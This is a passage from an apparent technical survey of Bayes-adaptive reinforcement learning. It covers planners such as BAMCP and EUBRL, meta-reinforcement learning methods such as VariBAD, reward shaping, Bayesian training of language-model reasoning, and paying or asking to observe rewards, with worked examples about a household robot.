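
1. Draw one model θ from the current belief. The whole simulation uses this model.
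2. At each node already in the tree, choose the action with the highest upper confidence bound, then draw the next state from θ. If N(h) is the number of simulations that have passed through history h, N(h, a) the number that took action a there, and Q(h, a) their average return, the bound is

$$Q(h,a)+c\sqrt{\frac{\log N(h)}{N(h,a)}}$$

3. On reaching a history that isn't in the tree, add a node for it.
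4. From there, follow a simple rollout policy in the same model until discounting makes further rewards negligible.
5. Pass the return back up the path, updating the average and the visit count of every action taken.

When time runs out, the agent takes the action with the highest average at the root, observes the real result, updates its real belief and searches again.

The second term of the bound directs simulations towards actions that the search has tried less often. Suppose that 60 of 100 simulations of the robot's four evenings began with the dishes and averaged 2.40, while the other 40 began with the desk and averaged 2.38. With c = 3, the bounds are 3.23 for the dishes and 3.40 for the desk, so the next simulation starts with the desk. This simulation uses only computing time, because no real evening passes.

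Guez and colleagues also draw only the parts of θ that a simulation uses. This "lazy sampling" made the search 35 times faster in a maze.

### Why one draw per simulation is enough

In BAMCP, θ stays fixed throughout each simulation, even when the simulated observations are evidence against it. Each node still gets the correct belief, because the observations determine which simulations reach that node.

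In the example of the old papers, suppose 1,000 simulations start with the test. On average, the papers matter in 100 of them and are rubbish in 900. The owner takes the sheet back in 80% of the first group and 20% of the second, so 80 + 180 = 260 simulations reach the node "sheet taken". The papers matter in 80 of those 260, or 4/13, which is the probability that Bayes' rule gave earlier. At the other node the share is 20/740, or 1/37, which is also correct.

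In general, for a history h of actions and next states, the share of simulations at h that carry model θ tends towards

$$\frac{b(\theta)\prod_i\pi(a_i\mid h_i)\,P_\theta(s_{i+1}\mid s_i,a_i)}{\sum_{\theta'}b(\theta')\prod_i\pi(a_i\mid h_i)\,P_{\theta'}(s_{i+1}\mid s_i,a_i)}$$

where π is the rule that chooses actions inside the tree. The factors of π are the same for every θ, so they cancel and leave Bayes' rule. They cancel only because the search chooses actions without looking at the θ it has drawn. If simulated robots tested the papers only when the papers really mattered, then every simulation that reached "sheet taken" would carry that hypothesis, and the search would treat a weak test as conclusive.

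*Better Optimism By Bayes* (2014) compares the computation needed for K simulations of T steps. Drawing at the root takes about K draws and one belief update, while drawing at every node takes about TK draws and many updates.

### How well BAMCP performs

BAMCP's simulations have the same distribution as those of a search with explicit belief updates, so the convergence result for ordinary tree search also applies to BAMCP. Guez and colleagues prove that, for a large enough c, the value at the root converges in probability to the Bayes-optimal value, apart from a small error caused by cutting simulations short. The bias after N simulations shrinks in proportion to log N / N.

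This result assumes unlimited computation. In practice, the search can take a long time to find a good plan among poor ones, and it is slow to settle close decisions even in small problems. In one bandit test of BAMCP, with γ = 0.95, one arm always gave a reward of 0.5 and the belief about the other was Beta(17, 19). The second arm is the right choice, but its value is only slightly higher (10.088 against 10.084), and BAMCP needed many simulations to choose it reliably.

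They compared total rewards on four problems: two joined loops with nine states, two grids with 25 and 100 states, and a 264-state maze with three flags. The agents had between 0.25 and 1.5 seconds to plan each step. BFS3 is a sparse forward search that keeps upper and lower bounds on values. SBOSS draws several models and combines them optimistically. The last row shows an earlier method by Dearden and others, which estimates the one-step value of information without learning a model. Its scores come from a previous paper that gave no timings.

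| Method | Two loops | 5×5 grid | 10×10 grid | Maze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BAMCP | 387.6 | 72.9 | 32.7 | 965.2 |
| BFS3 | 382.2 | 66 | 10.4 | 240.9 |
| SBOSS | 371.5 | 59.3 | 21.8 | 671.3 |
| BEB | 386 | 67.5 | 10 | 184.6 |
| One-step value of information | 326 | – | – | 817.6 |

BEB nearly matched BAMCP on the loops but did much worse in the maze, and it needed a different β for each problem. BFS3 did badly in the maze because its upper bounds stay too high until the tree is deep enough to contain a full solution. BAMCP needs only one lucky simulation to reach a reward, which raises the average return along that path and leads the planner to simulate it more often.

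Their last experiment had an unknown reward and known movement. An agent moves freely on an infinite grid where some cells contain a reward of 1, which it can collect once. Each column has an unknown parameter p and each row an unknown parameter q, and a cell contains a reward with probability pq. Finding a reward therefore makes rewards more likely in the rest of that row and column. The belief has no convenient formula, so the planner samples from it with a slower approximate method, which is practical only because BAMCP samples at the root of its search tree. The agent collected more when it had longer to plan. It collected less when the designers swapped the priors for rows and columns, although the expected share of cells with rewards was two in nine either way, so knowing how the rewards were arranged helped the agent.

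BAMCP normally assumes that the agent knows the reward function. *Active Reinforcement Learning with Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (2018) introduces BAMCP++, which extends BAMCP to an agent that incurs a penalty each time it observes a reward.

### The Chain problem

The five-state chain used to test BEETLE has been a standard benchmark since Strens introduced it in 2000. It tests whether a learner will give up the small, easy reward for returning to the start in order to pursue a larger one. To get the large reward, the learner must advance successfully four times to reach the last state, then once more while there. The intermediate steps give no reward. Because actions sometimes have the opposite effect, four advances in a row succeed only 41% of the time. Always trying to advance is still the best policy and achieves the known-model score of 3,677, while always trying to return scores about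 1,600.

Ma and Lee (2025), in *EUBRL*, collected these average scores for learners that start without knowing the dynamics:

| Algorithm | How it explores | Score |
|---|---|---|
| BEETLE | Approximate Bayes-optimal policy, prepared in advance | 1754 |
| BOSS | Combines several drawn models optimistically | 3003 |
| Mean-model planner | Doesn't explore deliberately | 3078 |
| RMAX | Assumes little-tried actions earn the maximum reward | 3090 |
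| Posterior sampling | Acts on one drawn model | 3158 |
| BEB | Bonus that shrinks like 1/n | 3430 |
| MBIE-EB | Bonus that shrinks like 1/√n | 3462 |
| VBRB | Bonus based on the variance of the belief | 3465 |
| EUBRL | Replaces uncertain rewards with a measure of uncertainty | 3473 |

The scores for BEETLE and the mean-model planner are older than the others and are exactly those that Poupart and colleagues published in 2006. The top four scores are too close to rank with confidence, since EUBRL's standard error is 16 and VBRB's is between 20 and 50. The clearest result is that planners with bonuses lose about 6% of the known-model score while learning, compared with 16% for the mean-model planner.

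### EUBRL

EUBRL, which Ma and Lee published in December 2025, also plans with the mean model. Adding a bonus to an estimated reward has a drawback: when the agent knows little, the estimate is unreliable but still affects the total. EUBRL therefore replaces part of the estimate instead of adding to it:

$$\tilde r(s,a)=(1-u)\,\bar R(s,b,a)+u\,E(s,a),\qquad u=\frac{E(s,a)}{E_{\max}}$$

E measures how much the models in the belief disagree about the reward and the next state, scaled by a factor that the designer chooses. For an action with the maximum uncertainty, u is 1 and the estimated reward has no influence. If E_max is 1, E is 0.5 and the estimated reward is 0.2, the planner uses a reward of 0.35, whereas adding E to the estimate as a bonus would give 0.7. As E approaches zero, the reward the planner uses approaches the estimate. Because the belief covers rewards as well as dynamics,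 the agent will also explore to learn an unknown reward, as long as it observes the rewards it earns.

Ma and Lee prove that EUBRL's regret and its number of bad steps grow at nearly the lowest rate any algorithm can achieve. They compare EUBRL with an agent that knows the true MDP, which is a stricter standard than BEB's. The proof needs a prior under which uncertainty shrinks like 1/√n, which fits Kolter and Ng's finding that an agent whose bonuses shrink faster can miss the best action forever. The regret bound reaches the optimal rate only after about |S|³|A|/(1−γ) steps. For the chain, with γ = 0.95, that is 5,000 steps, five times as long as the experiment.

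EUBRL can provably fail if the prior is confidently wrong. In a two-armed bandit, a prior that leaves little initial uncertainty can keep the agent on the worse arm for an unbounded number of steps.

On the same two loops that Guez and colleagues used, where the best possible score is 400, EUBRL averaged 395, BEB 386, posterior sampling 377 and the mean-model planner 233. BAMCP's 387.6 isn't directly comparable because the priors and planning limits were different. Ma and Lee tuned each method's settings on each task, with prior counts from 1 down to 10⁻⁸. The prior count matters a lot in a world without randomness. With nine states and a prior count of 1 for each, a transition seen once has a predicted probability of only 0.2, while a prior count of 10⁻⁸ makes that probability almost 1. The other Bayesian methods had nearly the same advantage, so tuning doesn't obviously explain EUBRL's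 lead, but its scores are for an agent with a well-chosen prior.

A harder test is DeepSea, an N×N grid where the only reward is in the far corner. To reach it, the agent must move right N times in a row, with a small penalty for each move. Choosing at random succeeds once in 2^N attempts, or about once in a million for N = 20. Posterior sampling became much less efficient as the grid grew, even without noise. Ma and Lee suspect this was because it drew new models too often. In a version with random slips and noisy rewards, EUBRL with a more exploratory prior solved the task in every run.

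### Planners from 2026

*Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications* (Hau and Abate, 2026) extends BAMCP to tasks such as visiting three places in order. The agent's position doesn't show which places it has visited, so the planner adds the agent's progress through the task to the hyperstate. On a slippery 10×10 grid, this planner completed the three-place task 99.8% of the time after 75 training episodes, while ordinary BAMCP completed it 7.8% of the time. The gap shows the importance of including everything relevant in the state, but it doesn't show that one search is better than the other, because ordinary BAMCP had no record of progress to plan with.

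The training also depended on small extra rewards for intermediate progress. Without them, the new planner had a success rate of 5.7% after 75 episodes and took 175 episodes to converge.

They also used the planner to balance a pole on a moving cart, where the state is continuous, so the planner can't count transitions. Instead, it trains several neural networks to predict what will happen, and its belief is a list of weights, one for each network. After each observation, it multiplies each network's weight by the probability that network gave to the observation. This is Bayes' rule for a finite list of hypotheses, so the agent can't learn anything that none of its networks represents. The agent learned two balancing tasks in 180 and 160 episodes, compared with 250 and 220 for a method without a model.

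de Vries, He and colleagues (2026), in *VariBASed*, replaced the search tree with a population of simulated futures, and used neural networks trained across many tasks to approximate the belief. On a grid with uncertain rewards, using a single graphics processor, their agent learned from less experience and in less time when they increased the planning budget.

The number of physical states is therefore no longer the main limit. Planners with explicit beliefs have handled mazes with hundreds of states, a simple continuous control task and, with a well-structured prior, an infinite grid. They need a belief that takes little computation to sample from and useful information that the search can reach. Ma and Lee still consider measuring uncertainty reliably at scale and planning efficiently with it to be open problems for agents built on large neural networks.

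## Learning to explore by training on many tasks

Planners such as BAMCP and EUBRL compute a belief, or draw models from it, while the agent acts. A designer can instead do most of the computation in advance by training a neural network on many tasks drawn from the prior. Researchers call this meta-reinforcement learning because the training produces a network that itself learns. The method requires a way to generate tasks, but no formula for the belief.

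### Why the training needs no posterior

To train the household robot this way, a designer writes a simulator that draws an owner's thank-you probability p from the flat prior, keeps it fixed for ten evenings, and then draws a new p for the next owner. The robot's policy is a recurrent neural network, which has an internal memory that changes with each input. Every evening the network receives the last chore and the owner's response, and outputs the next chore. The designer clears its memory only when the owner changes. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the network's weights to raise the total thank-yous over the ten evenings. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Hoppmann and Scholz, 2026) describes RL², a 2016 method of this kind, as the first landmark among memory-based learners.

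Training increases the average return over tasks drawn from the prior, and the policy can depend on everything the agent has observed. The policy that maximises this average is Bayes-optimal by definition, so training pushes the network towards it even if nothing in the network represents a probability. Beck, Vuorio and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, reach the same conclusion by treating the task's identity as the hidden state of a POMDP, which a history-dependent policy can solve.

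Bayes' rule still has an effect, through the frequencies in the training data. In the simulated runs where the robot sorted the desk on the first evening and heard nothing, ungrateful owners are over-represented and p averages 1/3. Washing the dishes brings more thank-yous on the later evenings of those runs, so training reinforces it. Among runs that share a history, owners occur in proportion to their posterior probability, as in BAMCP's simulations, because the network chooses its actions without seeing p.

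An actual network can fall short of this ideal. To reach it, the network's memory has to distinguish any two histories that call for different actions. For the robot, it is enough to remember the two counts and the number of evenings left.

Finding the best policy through training can also be hard, because exploring increases the reward only if the network already uses what it learns. Over ten evenings, a robot that tries the desk once and acts on the response gets 6.20 thank-yous, compared with 6.00 if it always washes the dishes. But a robot that tries the desk, ignores the response and goes back to the dishes gets only 5.90, so training discourages trying the desk unless the network learns to act on the response at the same time.

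The agent's later tasks must also come from the same distribution as its training tasks, because that distribution is its prior. A robot trained on owners drawn from Beta(1, 3) would never try the desk, like the pessimistic robot in the earlier comparison. Beck and colleagues describe a trade in which the agent learns faster later but needs more training data and is less general. The agent's behaviour also depends on which rewards the designer counts. If the first five evenings didn't count, the robot would lose nothing by spending all of them at the desk.

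*Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues, 2020) tested the theory by comparing trained recurrent networks with exact Bayes-optimal agents on prediction and bandit tasks. The two behaved alike. Their internal states also corresponded, in that one agent could approximately simulate the other. For the household robot, this would mean that one could translate the network's memory into something like the two counts and still predict its choices. This check requires a known exact solution, so it can't show directly that training works as well on larger problems.

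### A learned belief

A network like RL² learns what to remember from rewards alone. *VariBAD* adds a separate training signal for the memory. It represents the unknown task by a short list of numbers, m, and trains three parts together.

1. The encoder, a recurrent network, reads the states, actions and rewards so far. It outputs the mean and standard deviation of a Gaussian belief about m, written q(m | h_t), where h_t is the history.
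2. The decoder takes an m drawn from this belief and predicts the states and rewards of the entire trial, including steps that the encoder hasn't seen yet.
3. The policy takes the physical state together with the mean and standard deviation, and chooses an action.

The encoder and decoder learn by increasing

$$\mathbb E_{q(m\mid h_t)}\big[\log p(\text{whole trial}\mid m)\big]-\mathrm{KL}\big(q(m\mid h_t)\,\|\,q(m\mid h_{t-1})\big)$$

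at each time t. The first term is high when the belief leads to good predictions. The second, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the belief has moved from the previous one, so the encoder should change it only as much as the evidence justifies. The starting belief is a standard Gaussian. Predicting the future steps matters for an unknown reward, because the belief then has to contain information about rewards in places that the agent hasn't visited.

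Ordinary reinforcement learning trains the policy to maximise total reward. In principle, the reward signal could also train the encoder, but this proved unnecessary. Keeping the policy's and encoder's objectives separate made training faster and stopped them from interfering with each other. After training, the decoder is no longer needed and all the weights stay fixed. The agent adapts to a new task only by updating its belief.

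The paper's main example is an unknown-reward problem in which an agent starts in the bottom left corner of a grid and has to reach a goal hidden in a marked area. The agent has six episodes of 15 steps, and the goal stays in the same place throughout. If k cells could contain the goal, each has probability 1/k, and finding one empty raises the probability of each of the others to 1/(k − 1). The Bayes-optimal policy searches the possible cells systematically. Posterior sampling picks one possible cell, takes the shortest route there and then picks another, so it often crosses cells it has already ruled out.

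From the second episode onwards, the Bayes-optimal agent performs as well as an agent that knows where the goal is. VariBAD does so from the third episode, on average over 20 training runs, while posterior sampling needs all six episodes to do so. As the VariBAD agent searches, its decoder gives fewer cells any chance of containing the goal.

VariBAD is Bayesian only about m. It uses single best estimates for the decoder's weights and approximates the true posterior with a Gaussian. Fellows, Kaplowitz and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Exploration Networks*, argue that VariBAD therefore isn't Bayes-optimal even in the limit. This objection is strongest when training tasks are scarce, because the weights describe what the tasks have in common, and unlimited tasks would leave little uncertainty about that.

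Their other objection is that meta-reinforcement learning in general requires designers to sample realistic environments, which they often can't do. For an unknown human reward, the designer would need to simulate owners whose values and reactions resemble those of real owners.

### Shaping the training reward

Because training can take so long to discover useful exploration, designers often add pseudo-rewards, for example for reaching new states. These can make up for value of information that the learner's own estimates leave out. But the network may then learn to collect pseudo-rewards at the expense of real ones. Lidayan and colleagues prove which pseudo-rewards are safe in this setting. The designer chooses a potential φ(h), which scores how desirable a history is, and adds

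$$F(h_t)=\gamma\,\phi(h_t)-\phi(h_{t-1})$$

to the reward at each step. Over T steps, the discounted pseudo-rewards add up to

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\gamma^{t-1}F(h_t)=\gamma^T\phi(h_T)-\phi(h_0)$$

because everything in between cancels. The agent's actions can't change φ(h₀). If φ is bounded, the other term vanishes as T grows. In a task with a fixed last step, the designer can remove it by setting the potential to zero at the end. Every policy's return therefore shifts by the same amount, and the Bayes-optimal policy stays optimal.

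Lidayan and colleagues also prove the converse, that for any pseudo-reward without this form, there is some BAMDP in which it makes a worse policy look best. Andrew Ng and others proved the corresponding theorem in 1999 for ordinary MDPs, where φ could depend only on the physical state. In a BAMDP, φ can also depend on what the agent has learned. The agent's history must contain only the real rewards, because the pseudo-rewards aren't evidence about the task.

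They tested this on a bandit problem with two arms. One arm pays 1 with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.1, assigned at random, and the agent has ten pulls. Without shaping, a recurrent network explored too much at first and only gradually stopped. They then set φ to the number of times the agent had pulled the first arm that paid out. With this shaping, the network reached low regret sooner and still converged to the optimal strategy. When they used the same count directly as a pseudo-reward, the network settled on a worse strategy of continuing to pull the first arm that paid, even if later pulls showed it was the bad one.

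The Bayes-optimal policy averages 8.38 payouts over ten pulls. An agent that switches arms after every failure until its first success, and then stays with that arm, averages 8.10. It settles on the bad arm about 6% of the time.

However, the problem is an easy test of exploration. A success on one arm is exactly as informative as a failure on the other, so the agent always learns the same amount from either arm, and the Bayes-optimal policy is to pull the one that currently looks better. The experiment shows that shaping can speed up training without changing the result, but it doesn't show that shaping helps a network learn to give up reward for information.

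In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent trains on one task over many episodes. If the potential never falls during training and has an upper limit, it must eventually stop rising noticeably, and from then on it can hardly distort the choice of policy. In the Mountain Car problem, a car in a valley must first drive up the opposite slope to build up speed. When the car was rewarded for its distance from the bottom, it learned to avoid the goal and collect more of these rewards. Using its current distance as a potential was safe but didn't help. Using a smoothed record of the greatest distance reached so far as the potential helped the car learn to reach the goal sooner, without teaching it to avoid the goal.

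### Learning values without a model

Some Bayesian methods learn the values of actions from experience, without a model of the dynamics. Fellows and colleagues prove that existing methods of this kind can be arbitrarily far from Bayes-optimal. Their proof applies to methods that keep a belief about values, such as BootDQN+Prior, but not to RL².

Like the mean-model planner, some of these methods hold the belief fixed when they look ahead. Others, including BootDQN+Prior, average an action's optimal values under each θ, as Dearden and colleagues' planner did before it added VPI. According to the theorem, such methods can learn only mixtures of policies, each optimal for some known θ. In the Tiger problem, an agent that knows the tiger's location never listens at the doors, so no mixture of such agents listens either.

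Fellows and colleagues treat such a mixture as equivalent to choosing the action with the highest average value, but the two can differ. Their conclusion still holds, as the example of the old papers shows. With two evenings left, the averaging rule made the robot wait instead of testing. With unlimited evenings and a discount factor just below 1, the robot would wait every evening and earn 0, less than it would get by throwing the papers out untested. Scaling up all the rewards scales up this loss by the same factor, so the loss has no upper limit.

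Their remedy, the Bayesian exploration network (BEN), makes values depend on the whole history:

$$Q(h,a)=\mathbb E\big[\,r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(h',a')\,\big]$$

This is the Bellman equation over hyperstates, with the history h in place of the hyperstate and h′ for the history after the next observation. BEN keeps a belief about the distribution of the quantity in brackets. Fellows and colleagues prove that this leads to the same optimal policy as a belief about the full dynamics. The quantity is a single number, however complex the state, and distributions in fewer dimensions can be estimated from fewer samples. They cite a standard result for one estimation method, which requires 19 samples in two dimensions and 842,000 in ten to reach the same accuracy.

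BEN uses a recurrent network for Q, a second network for the randomness of the bracketed quantity, and a third for the agent's uncertainty about the second network's parameters. Only the third represents a Bayesian posterior, and it does so approximately. BEN learns the Q network's weights by optimisation, and it is guaranteed to be Bayes-optimal only if it runs that optimisation to completion after every observation. In practice, it takes a few steps.

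The main test was a 7×7 grid with four victims to rescue and eight hazards, where the agent could listen for clues. BootDQN+Prior collected more reward than a recurrent network trained by a standard method, but unlike BEN, it never learned to listen. In another version of the test, the designers first trained BEN on simulations of related grids, then gave it a single episode in a new one. BEN rescued every victim and avoided every hazard, while a variant whose values ignored the history kept hitting hazards. BEN performed worse with less of this training, so its best result also depended on having a suitable simulator.

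### Planning with a learned belief

VariBAD's policy chooses actions without looking ahead. VariBASeD, a method by de Vries and colleagues, adds planning. It simulates possible futures, called particles, from the current hyperstate. At each simulated step, every particle draws an action from the current policy and an outcome from the learned model, and then the encoder updates that particle's belief. The planner copies particles with high rewards and high estimated values, and drops the others. The policy then learns to imitate the planner's choices. Because beliefs change during the simulations, the planner can credit an action for the information it would reveal.

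The belief is a learned approximation, as in VariBAD. To reduce the approximation's errors, the planner draws several possible tasks from the belief and reweights them by how well each explains the latest simulated observation. This applies one step of Bayes' rule but treats the previous belief as exact.

The benefit of more planning reported earlier came from a grid with a hidden goal and six episodes of ten steps. The agent did substantially better when it planned four steps ahead with 32 particles than when it planned one step ahead with eight. In a second problem, the agent had 20 attempts to find the highest point of an unknown function, and using more particles slightly reduced its performance. De Vries and colleagues suspect that using few particles adds useful randomness to the training data.

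Their RL² baseline didn't learn at all in these experiments. They acknowledge that poor tuning may be the reason, so the comparison provides little evidence about how much planning adds to a well-trained network. The failure does illustrate how much the theory of meta-reinforcement learning depends on the assumption that optimisation succeeds.

### Reasoning in language models

Language models trained by reinforcement learning sometimes abandon an approach partway through a problem and try another. *Beyond Markovian* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) treats this as Bayes-adaptive exploration. The state is the question plus the reasoning so far, and an action is the next 128 tokens (words or parts of words). The unknown θ is the correct answer. The reward for each step is how much it increases the probability that the model would answer correctly if it stopped there, and a final reward depends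 on whether the answer is right.

One argument is that ordinary reinforcement learning gives a model no reason to reflect, because memorising the training answers is already optimal. Suppose four answers are equally likely and the model gets a reward when it reaches the right one. A policy that can't react to rewards succeeds a quarter of the time, while one that can rule out wrong answers and continue always succeeds. With more candidates, the gap grows exponentially with the depth of the search tree.

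Their algorithm, BARL, samples five solutions to each training question and collects their answers y_i as hypotheses, along with the correct answer. For each reasoning step, it calculates a value Q_i under every hypothesis and trains the model on the weighted sum, with weights

$$w_i\;\propto\;\pi(y_i\mid s_t)\prod_{k<t}e^{-\beta\,|r_k-r_i(s_k,a_k)|}$$

The first factor is the model's own probability of answer y_i at this point. The product lowers the weight of a hypothesis whose predicted rewards r_i differ from the actual rewards r_k. With β = 1, an answer with probability 0.6 whose predictions have been wrong by a total of 1 gets a weight of 0.22 before rescaling. An answer with probability 0.3 whose predictions have been wrong by a total of 0.1 gets 0.27, so it now counts for more.

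The table shows average accuracy in per cent on four mathematics benchmarks. GRPO is a standard training method that rewards only correct final answers. The "progress" baseline adds the same step-by-step reward as BARL but uses only the correct answer.

| Model | Before training | GRPO | Progress | BARL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 25.6 | 58.4 | 59.6 | 60.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 38.4 | 63.5 | 64.5 | 65.1 |
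| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 52.5 | 58.9 | 58.7 | 59.3 |

The comparison with the progress baseline isolates the effect of weighting several hypotheses, which added 0.6 or 0.7 points. In tests on the smallest model, BARL used up to 39% fewer tokens than the progress baseline and up to 50% fewer than GRPO. Models that reflected more often weren't more accurate, and the untrained model reflected more than the one trained with BARL.

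The Bayesian element is a weighting used in training. Its first factor is the model's estimate, which need not follow Bayes' rule. The correct answer is always among the hypotheses, and it predicts the rewards perfectly because the algorithm uses it to calculate them. The trained model receives no rewards when it solves a new problem, so it can't make the updates that let the adaptive policy succeed in the four-answer example. It can only use any signs of a mistake that it has learned to recognise in its own reasoning.

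*Bayes-Adaptive MDPs for Rollout Allocation to Enhance GRPO Training* (Moradi Kalarde, Toroghi and colleagues, 2026) applied the BAMDP to the training procedure. GRPO has the model attempt each question several times and reinforces the attempts that did better than the others. If all the attempts succeed or all fail, none did better than the others, so the model learns nothing from that question. Standard GRPO nevertheless gives every question the same number of attempts.

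AdaRoll-GRPO chooses which question to attempt next. Each question has an unknown success probability with a flat Beta prior, and each attempt adds 1 to its count of successes or failures, as with the household robot's desk. The planner receives a reward only after the last attempt, equal to the smallest variance of results on any question. Suppose one question has had a success and a failure, and another has had two failures. The first already has the maximum variance of 1/4, and the second has none. The belief about the second is Beta(1, 3), so another attempt at it has a 1/4 chance of succeeding, which would raise its variance above zero.

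Value iteration solves this problem exactly before training starts and stores the answers in a table, so allocating attempts requires no planning during training. This works only for small batches because the number of possible combinations of counts grows quickly, from 735,471 with four questions and 16 attempts to more than two trillion with eight questions and 32 attempts, although many are equivalent because the questions start with identical priors.

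Moradi Kalarde and colleagues tested the method on four language models and four reasoning datasets, using GRPO and two variants of it. Accuracy rose in all 42 comparisons for the same total number of attempts. With standard GRPO, the gains ranged from 0.15 points for Qwen 2-Math-1.5B on the GSM8K mathematics dataset to 11.2 points for Gemma 3-4B on a commonsense dataset. These gains are probably somewhat overstated, because the researchers chose among six objectives by comparing accuracy on the same test questions. But most of the other objectives also usually beat standard GRPO.

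AdaRoll-GRPO is the most fully Bayesian of these methods, with an exact belief and an exactly optimal plan for the model it assumes. But its belief is about how often the language model will succeed on each question, so the language model itself does no Bayesian reasoning.

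## Paying or asking to learn the reward

So far, the household robot has heard the owner's thank-yous without having to ask. Suppose instead that it can find out whether a chore pleased the owner only by interrupting to ask, and that each interruption reduces its total reward. The robot then has to decide which questions are worth asking as well as which chores to do.

### Preferences nobody has written down

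Decision theorists have studied a version of this problem in which people don't fully know their own tastes. In *Adaptive Utility*, Cyert and DeGroot (1987) describe an approach they first published in 1975, in which a person starts with a belief about their own utility function and revises it with experience. Someone who orders an unfamiliar dish pays partly for the meal and partly to find out whether they like it. Cyert and DeGroot call such exploration an investment with a payoff in information, and note that investing more in the early periods lets the person learn their tastes sooner.

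Houlding (2008), in *Sequential Decision Making with Adaptive Utility*, found that the idea had since received little attention. He argued that a person who accepts the traditional axioms of utility theory should maximise utility averaged over their belief about their own preferences. This is the Bayes criterion, with θ representing the person's tastes.

When a machine decides on someone's behalf, it can ask. Boutilier (2002), in *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems*, models a system that may put questions to a user before it makes one final decision. The hidden state is the user's utility function, which never changes. A typical question is whether the user would prefer some outcome to a gamble that gives the best outcome with probability 0.9 and the worst otherwise. With utilities scaled from 0 to 1, an error-free yes means that the outcome's utility is at least 0.9.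 Each question q has a cost c(q), and its one-step value of information is

$$\mathrm{VOI}(q)=\sum_r\Pr(r\mid q,b)\,\max_d \mathbb E[u(d)\mid b_r]-\max_d\mathbb E[u(d)\mid b]$$

where d is a decision, r an answer and b_r the belief after that answer. Earlier work asked the question with the highest value and stopped when no question was worth its cost.

Boutilier gives an example where a system following this rule asks nothing, although it should. Six outcomes form a ring. The user values two neighbouring ones at about 0.95 each and the other four at about 0.05, but the system doesn't know which two. For each neighbouring pair, there is a decision that yields one or the other with equal probability. A seventh outcome is safe, with a utility of about 0.75. If the system asks about one outcome and the user turns out to value it, two pairs are still possible. Choosing the decision for one of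 them is worth 0.95 if that pair is right and 0.50 if it is wrong, which averages to 0.725. This is below 0.75, so no single answer changes the decision and every question has a one-step value of zero. But two or three questions would identify the pair. Asking them raises the expected utility from 0.75 to about 0.90, after subtracting 0.02 per question and ignoring errors in the answers.

Treating the questions as a sequence of actions in a POMDP solves this problem in principle. In practice, Boutilier had to approximate the value function, and his system often got stuck in loops or asked nonsensical questions. He also notes that averaging over utility functions makes sense only if their scales are comparable. The same difficulty arose earlier, when multiplying one candidate reward by ten changed the best chore.

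*Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (Regan and Boutilier, 2009) extended elicitation to the reward function of a whole MDP, aiming for only as much precision as a near-optimal policy needs. A recent example of the ask-or-decide structure is *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents* (2026), in which an agent facing a simulated patient either asks about one clinical finding, which subtracts 0.03 from its reward, or commits to a final action. A final action worth 0.90 therefore earns 0.81 after three questions. The hidden state is the patient's condition, and the designers specify by hand what each action is worth in each condition.

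### A price on every reward

An agent that acts many times can spread its questions out and use each answer in later choices. Krueger, Evans and colleagues (2020), in *Active Reinforcement Learning*, a paper first presented at a 2016 workshop, define this problem. At every step the agent chooses an action a and also whether to pay a fixed query cost c to see the reward. If i is 1 when it pays and 0 when it doesn't, its return is

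$$\sum_t\big(r_t-c\,i_t\big)$$

Unseen rewards count in full. The agent sees a reward immediately or never, and can't ask about past or imagined actions.

In *Active Reinforcement Learning with Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, Schulze and Evans motivate the problem with a medical trial of two cheap treatments, where having doctors evaluate the result costs £5,000 per patient. After 200 patients, the two treatments look almost equally good. An ordinary bandit algorithm cannot take into account that another evaluation may not be worth £5,000.

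They reduce the problem to a BAMDP by adding a null observation, ⊥, which the agent receives in place of the reward when it doesn't pay. The agent doesn't update its belief on ⊥, though it can still learn about the dynamics from the next state. Each action now comes in two versions, with values

$$Q(s,b,a,0)=\bar R(s,b,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb E\big[V^*(s',b_{s'})\big]$$

$$Q(s,b,a,1)=\bar R(s,b,a)-c+\gamma\,\mathbb E\big[V^*(s',b_{s',r})\big]$$

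where b_{s′} is the belief after seeing only the next state and b_{s′,r} the belief after seeing the reward too. The agent should pay when the second expectation, discounted, exceeds the first by more than c.

In the earlier example, the robot has ten evenings, washing the dishes pleases the owner with probability 0.6, and the probability that sorting the desk pleases the owner has a flat prior. If each question subtracts 0.1 from the reward, the best policy is to sort the desk on the first evening and ask whether the owner was pleased. If so, the robot sorts the desk again and asks once more. After a second good answer it sorts the desk every evening without asking, and after any bad answer it washes the dishes from then on. The expected total reward is 6.18, compared with 6.37 when questions subtract nothing and 6.00 when the robot never asks. If a question subtracts more than about 0.22,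 never asking is best.

In bandit problems, the optimal agent asks to see its reward at every step for a while and then never asks again. Krueger and colleagues explain that an agent that doesn't ask now will have the same information at the next step and less time to use an answer, so asking will be less worthwhile then. The agent should therefore try an apparently worse arm only if it will ask to see the reward.

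Paying for too many inspections can turn a gain into a loss. In one pair of runs from *Verifiable Hidden Dynamics Play* (2026), a language model had to choose one of 14 candidates and pay for each inspection. Before training, it found its eventual choice early but still inspected all 14, spending 134 and finishing with a net value of −40.71. After training, it chose the same candidate after eight inspections costing 27, for a net value of 66.29.

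### Why the usual exploration methods never pay

Many methods that explore well when rewards are visible never pay to observe a reward in this setting. An agent that knows the MDP has no reason to pay, because it would learn nothing from seeing the reward. Posterior sampling plans as if its sampled model were true, so it never pays. Optimistic methods raise the estimated rewards of unfamiliar actions and plan as if the raised estimates were correct, so they never pay either.

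Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action directly from experience, fails in a different way. Paying leads to the same next state as not paying and costs c more. Because the learner's state doesn't include its belief, its value estimates can't account for the benefit of knowing more. It may sometimes pay while acting at random, but it learns to stop paying.

A planner that calculates the one-step value of information does sometimes pay to ask, but it stops asking too soon, for the same reason as in the ring example. Suppose the robot has thirty evenings left, a question costs 0.1, and its belief about the desk is Beta(2, 2). A good answer raises the mean from 0.5 to 0.6, which only equals the reward for washing the dishes, and a bad one lowers it to 0.4, so one question can't improve the robot's choice. But asking tonight, and once more after a good answer, is worth 18.31, compared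 with 18.00 for washing the dishes every evening.

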